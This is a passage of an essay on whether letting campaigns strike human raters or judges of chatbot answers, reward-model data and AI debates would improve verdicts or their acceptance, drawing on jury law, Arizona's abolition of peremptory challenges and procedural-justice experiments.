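Discarding disputed items has a similar drawback to discarding dissenting raters. *Omni-Reward* (2025) built a benchmark for testing reward models and discarded 15 percent of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better output. Some of those samples may have been confusing, but others may have been the close questions on which the choice of raters matters most.

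A better filter would compare raters with others in their own group. The NUTMEG method estimates a separate answer for each group, so a minority rater who agrees with the rest of the minority does not look careless. In simulations with an 80–20 split, its estimates of raters' reliability correlated with their true reliability at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for a standard method. On real ratings, Ivey and colleagues found that NUTMEG helped a model predict what different groups consider polite, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They think this is probably because people's groups had little to do with what they found offensive.

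### A case for a few strikes

The case for strikes is stronger when they target careless, conflicted or malicious raters whom the developer's own checks miss. Futurism, drawing on internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reported that contributors to a Scale AI project for Google submitted gibberish, false information and AI-generated text in 2023 and 2024, although the project was supposed to employ experts. Scale AI told Inc. that it had clear safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). An outside critic who could inspect a sample of the ratings would have more reason to look for such problems than a supplier that hopes to keep its contract.

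Raters who always push in one direction do more harm than those who click at random. Suppose honest raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40. If 15 percent of the pool clicks at random, A still wins with 58.5 percent. If 20 percent always picks B, B wins 52 to 48. These one-sided raters might work for a campaign or be exaggerating their own views. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that standard training methods assume honest answers, although raters can gain by misreporting their preferences to steer the finished model.

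A rival campaign might know that several raters work for its opponent. But it would also like to remove honest raters who disagree with it, and their ratings may look just like a paid partisan's. Evidence other than the raters' opinions is therefore safer. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using test questions with unambiguous answers and the time a rater spends on each task. But if a campaign has to produce such evidence, it is making a challenge for cause.

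A few strikes that require no stated reason could let a campaign act on suspicions it can't prove, provided that each replacement comes from the same group as the person struck. The majority's campaign then couldn't gain seats by striking minority raters. In the three-seat example, the minority would still appear on 49 percent of panels.

A low cap on strikes would also limit the damage if the developer had no replacements for struck raters. With 50 strikes in a pool of 1,000, the majority's campaign could cut the minority's share only from 20 percent to about 16 percent. But even with replacements, a campaign could get the minority's firmest members replaced by milder ones, and checking a quota based on religion or party would not reveal the change.

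## Does a say in choosing the judge make the verdict more acceptable?

Even if a few strikes barely change the ratings, a developer might grant them so that the campaigns accept the result. In *Swain*, the Supreme Court assumed that strikes reassure the parties. Researchers can test this assumption by asking losers how fair the decision was or counting how many appeal, without knowing which verdicts were right.

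### Why losers accept a loss

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began the research on this question in the 1970s. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the field, describes the two kinds of control they distinguished. Process control is the parties' influence over which evidence and arguments the decider hears, and decision control is their influence over the outcome. Parties who bargain with each other have both. In a trial with lawyers, they keep process control but give up decision control. If an official gathers the evidence and then rules, they have neither.

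Thibaut and Walker described several procedures for resolving disputes to American students, leaving out words like "judge" and "lawyer", and asked which was fairest. A strong majority chose the one in which advocates for each side argue before a third party who decides. Later studies found the same preference in European countries where judges lead the investigation. People in Asian countries were split between this procedure and mediation.

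A chance to speak seems to matter even to people who can't reject the decision. In *Decision Control and Process Control Effect on Procedural Fairness Judgements*, Lind, Lissak and Conlon (1983) placed 119 students in an apparent conflict with someone else. They varied how much the students controlled the hearing, whether the decision was binding and whether the students won. Students with more control over the hearing thought the procedure fairer, whether or not the decision was binding.

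Litigants with money at stake behave similarly. In the 1980s, New Jersey began sending car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to non-binding arbitration, hoping to clear a backlog. Few of these cases would have gone to trial, so the hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92 to 45 percent of cases. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side more important than winning.

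MacCoun also describes a study of arbitration in federal courts, where litigants could reject an award and go to trial. Their ratings of the procedure's fairness predicted acceptance better than the size of the award did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). This is a correlation, and litigants who were pleased with their awards may have rated the procedure more generously. But the general pattern is well supported. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, found across 45 studies that fair procedures matter most to people who get bad outcomes.

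Thibaut and Walker thought people value fair procedures because they expect better outcomes from them. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that a procedure also shows people whether the authorities are neutral, trustworthy and respectful towards them. If Thibaut and Walker are right, a veto should reassure a party only if the party thinks it improves its chances, but if Tyler and Lind are right, being consulted might be enough.

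Striking a judge gives a party no extra time to speak and affects the outcome only indirectly, so it differs from the usual form of both kinds of control. Research on having a voice at the hearing therefore can't show that strikes have the same effect. Strikes might make the verdict more acceptable by increasing trust in the judge. According to Hensler's *Judging arbitration*, people required to arbitrate care about their own involvement, dignified treatment and whether the arbitrator seemed unbiased. A party that has removed the candidate it trusted least may find it easier to believe that the remaining one is unbiased.

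Some parties may not want a say in choosing the judge. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*, a survey of 413 litigants in three American states, found that they preferred third parties to be in control and particularly disliked having to decide which rules would govern the procedure.

### An experiment on choosing who decides

Most procedural justice research concerns what people may say at a hearing rather than who hears them. Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, come closer to testing vetoes. Their participants earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a puzzle. A decider then redistributed the tokens between two participants. In some sessions, each of the two could choose a person or an algorithm as the decider, and if they disagreed, the choice between them was random. In other sessions, the researchers chose the type of decider. The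 334 participants who weren't deciders each rated six decisions for satisfaction and fairness on seven-point scales.

| | Effect on satisfaction | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Having a say in who decides | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Losing tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.72 |
| Decision follows no consistent principle | −0.76 | −1.38 |

Having a say made no measurable difference. The standard errors were about 0.12 and 0.13 points, so a true benefit of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. Participants who got the kind of decider they had asked for were no happier than those whose choice was not drawn. Chugunova and Luhan had expected a benefit, because other experiments had found that people like rules better when they have chosen them.

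Consistency mattered far more to participants than a say in choosing the judge. They tolerated principles they disagreed with, such as an equal split, but not a decision that redistributed earnings from effort and didn't touch winnings from luck. A developer might therefore gain more acceptance by making raters apply one standard than by letting campaigns choose the raters.

However, the experiment left out much of what makes strikes attractive. Participants chose between a person and an algorithm but knew nothing about the person's past decisions, so they couldn't remove a known opponent. In some sessions, they learned which of two paintings the decider and the other participant preferred, a standard way to create weak group loyalties. This lowered both ratings by about 0.3 points, although the effect on fairness was less certain. Yet the decider's possible bias didn't make participants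 more likely to choose the algorithm. About 64 percent chose it in these sessions, compared with 63 percent when nobody knew the others' preferences.

A closer test would show one group the records of five judges and let each person strike two. Each person in a second group would get the same judge and verdict as someone in the first, but without striking anyone. Any difference in acceptance would come from the choice rather than from a friendlier judge. If acceptance ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the test would need about 390 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points.

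Such a test might even show that strikes make losing harder to accept. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that people who have a voice in a process expect to get what they want. If strikes raise expectations in the same way, a party that helped choose the judge may be more disappointed when it loses. Wilf's rejection of the COVID-19 verdict shows at least that a party can help choose the judges and still disagree with them.

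Arbitration usually gives the parties more say over who decides than a court does, but this doesn't seem to make people trust it more. *Justice in arbitration* (2021) reports three experiments in which consumers thought courts were more just than arbitration, whatever the outcome. But consumers are less familiar with arbitration, so many may not have known they could have a say.

### Arizona's lawyers and judges

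Arizona's abolition of strikes offers evidence from people who had used them in real trials. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Justice system actors’ perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, surveyed 195 people who work in the state's legal system. Judges and lawyers differed significantly in their support for abolition. They also disagreed about its effect on challenges for cause and about whether it had made fair jurors from a representative cross-section of the community harder to choose. Judges who supported the reform mostly cited efficiency. Trial lawyers regretted losing control over jury selection and thought this loss made trials and their outcomes seem less fair.

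This is good evidence that lawyers value strikes, but it doesn't show that defendants do. Lawyers had lost a professional tool and judges had gained a simpler procedure. But MacCoun reports that lawyers and their clients emphasise similar things when they judge whether a procedure is fair, so lawyers' views may be a rough guide to what their clients would say.

The lawyers' objection is about more than a feeling of control. Like Harawa, supporters of a bill to restore strikes argued that strikes were a last resort when a judge wrongly denied a challenge for cause, according to *Arizona Eliminates Peremptory Challenges*.

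Lawyers also disagreed about the new rule. KJZZ's *Why defense attorneys are split on Arizona's new jury selection rule* reported that defence lawyers were divided, while one county's chief prosecutor testified in favour of the bill. Judges seem to have been more comfortable with the rule. In June 2022, 72 percent of the state's trial judges said they had no concerns about jury selection under it, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *Jury Selection Changes in Arizona Lead to More Representative Juries*. The Initiative is an advocacy group that welcomed the change, and the judges had worked under the rule for only about six months.

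### Experts, juries and algorithms

People who aren't parties to a dispute may judge it differently. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users real, divisive posts by other people, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove the post or leave it up. They attributed each decision to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated the decider on five questions about satisfaction, trust, fairness and authority, which together gave a score with a 20-point range.

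Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, though the researchers had expected juries to do best because they were the most democratic option. The panels' one-point lead over contractors could have been due to chance. Agreement with the decision mattered much more than who had made it, with an expected difference of about 7.4 points between someone who strongly disagreed and someone who strongly agreed.

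There is a limit to how much any selection procedure can raise acceptance of a verdict on a divisive question. Suppose half of a chatbot's users think an answer about abortion is slanted and the other half think it is fair. If strikes change the panel's verdict, one half becomes more satisfied and the other less, so average acceptance hardly changes.

Participants' comments suggest that vetting could help a little. About a quarter worried that nobody had vetted the jurors rigorously enough, and 30 percent worried that jurors would impose their own views. But Pan and colleagues didn't vary who sat on the panels or who chose the jurors, so we don't know whether users would prefer vetting by opposing parties to vetting by the platform.

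People can also distrust a judge that looks impartial. About half of the participants named the algorithm the most impartial of the four, yet about a third named it the least trustworthy. Some thought it couldn't understand context. Similarly, most participants in *Ruled by robots* chose the algorithm, but they were slightly more satisfied with the decisions people made.

Opinions of AI judges also depend on what people compare them with. In a hiring study described in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, half the respondents first considered how likely an AI system was to discriminate against them, and the other half first considered how likely human recruiters were to do so. The second group viewed AI more favorably. A developer could exploit this by reminding users of human bias before asking whether they accept an AI judge, so surveys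 of acceptance should vary whether they ask about humans or AI first.

### Whose acceptance counts?

*Procedure*, an early article on preferences among legal procedures, argued that the views of the disputing parties should get the most attention because the choice of procedure affects them directly. That makes sense when two companies arbitrate a contract, but less sense for a chatbot, because the campaigns that argue about its answers are only a small part of the public that reads them.

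Suppose two campaigns each represent a different 10 percent of a chatbot's users and agree on a panel. If 90 percent of their supporters accept its verdict but only 40 percent of other users do, half of all users reject it, which asking only the campaigns would not reveal. The other users might object that the campaigns traded away something those users cared about, or that the panel has no members like them.

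Fair procedures may also do least to win acceptance from people with the deepest objections. MacCoun describes a survey of union members from different ethnic groups, most of whom were more willing to accept a supervisor's decision if they thought the procedure was fair. The exceptions were those who identified strongly with their minority group and only weakly with American society. Other studies found that people care more about fair treatment in disputes within their own group and more about the outcome in disputes with another group, which are closer to disputes between two hostile political camps.

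Strong moral beliefs have a similar effect. In experiments by the psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague, people with independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair, however fair the trial had been. In another of Skitka's studies, deeply held moral beliefs were a better predictor of whether people accepted threatening decisions by courts and legislatures than their views of the procedure were. Someone who regards abortion as murder, or a ban as an attack on women, is unlikely to accept a verdict against her view just because her side vetoed two raters. MacCoun isn't sure how far this goes, since litigants also feel strongly about their own cases and still care about procedure.

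In an article abstracted in *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2016), however, Esaiasson and colleagues argue that democratic governments can do little to get people to accept policy decisions by changing how they make them.

Vetoes also affect the people who are struck. Tyler and Lind argue that people infer their standing in a group from its procedures. If so, a rater who is struck without a reason may conclude that her judgment is unwelcome. In college debate, both teams may be content with a judge they have rated highly, but coaches and debaters of colour have objected that the rating system keeps Black judges out. A developer that surveyed only the opposing parties would miss this kind of problem.

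AI debaters don't need to find the verdict acceptable. If two copies of a model argue about a mathematics problem during training, the losing copy has no sense of fairness and won't appeal or campaign against the result. Strikes in such a debate are therefore worth having only if they improve the verdicts or the training. The argument from legitimacy applies when the debaters represent people, for instance when a company and its critics use a debate to decide whether a model is safe to release. Even then, strikes might do little to reassure the critics if their AI debater chose them for reasons the critics don't understand. The critics would probably need to make the strikes themselves, or at least be able to overrule the AI's choices.

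### Can a veto make a biased panel look fair?

If strikes make verdicts more acceptable, they can make bad verdicts more acceptable too. In the earlier example where only the company knows the judges' leanings, the critic does worse with strikes than with a random draw. If being able to strike judges reassures her, she might still prefer strikes to the random draw.

MacCoun takes this danger seriously. He describes a case in which the lawyers had worked out a settlement that the plaintiff might have refused because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. After telling her story, she agreed to the settlement. The hearing gave her something she wanted, but it was also an easy way to get her consent. Critics of procedural justice research worry that authorities can use respectful treatment to distract people from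 unfair outcomes.

Some of the evidence suggests that this danger is limited for strikes. Chugunova and Luhan found that having a say adds nothing to satisfaction, and if so, it can't do much to disguise a bad decision. The benefit and the danger depend on the same effect, so a developer who promises that strikes will increase acceptance can't also dismiss the risk that strikes will make a biased panel look fair.

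Just telling people a procedure is fair may not persuade them either. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* (1993) reports an experiment that found no evidence that perceptions of fair procedure affect an institution's legitimacy. MacCoun finds the experiment unconvincing because it varied only what people heard about the US Supreme Court, whose behaviour the researcher could not change.

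But people may trust a panel without asking who chose it. In Pan and colleagues' study, only 2 percent of participants suggested that expert panels would carry out the platform's agenda, compared with about 25 percent for paid contractors, even though participants had little information about how the experts were selected. A company could exploit this trust by calling evaluators it chose an independent panel, and giving a critic a token veto might make that description more convincing.

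One safeguard is to compare what the parties believe about a panel with how it behaves, as MacCoun suggests for legal procedures. Suppose a campaign that has used its strikes thinks the panel wrongly marks its side's answers as slanted 10 percent of the time, but tests with mirrored answers put the figure at 25 percent. The campaign's approval then rests partly on a mistake. The developer should show both campaigns these results before they decide whether to accept the panel, and again after the verdict, because people may judge a procedure differently at those two times. In a study MacCoun cites, before a decision people preferred procedures that promised them good outcomes, but afterwards they judged procedures by how well they had been treated. Acceptance from a campaign that has lost and seen the panel's error rates is much better evidence of legitimacy than acceptance from one that knows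 only that it had two strikes.
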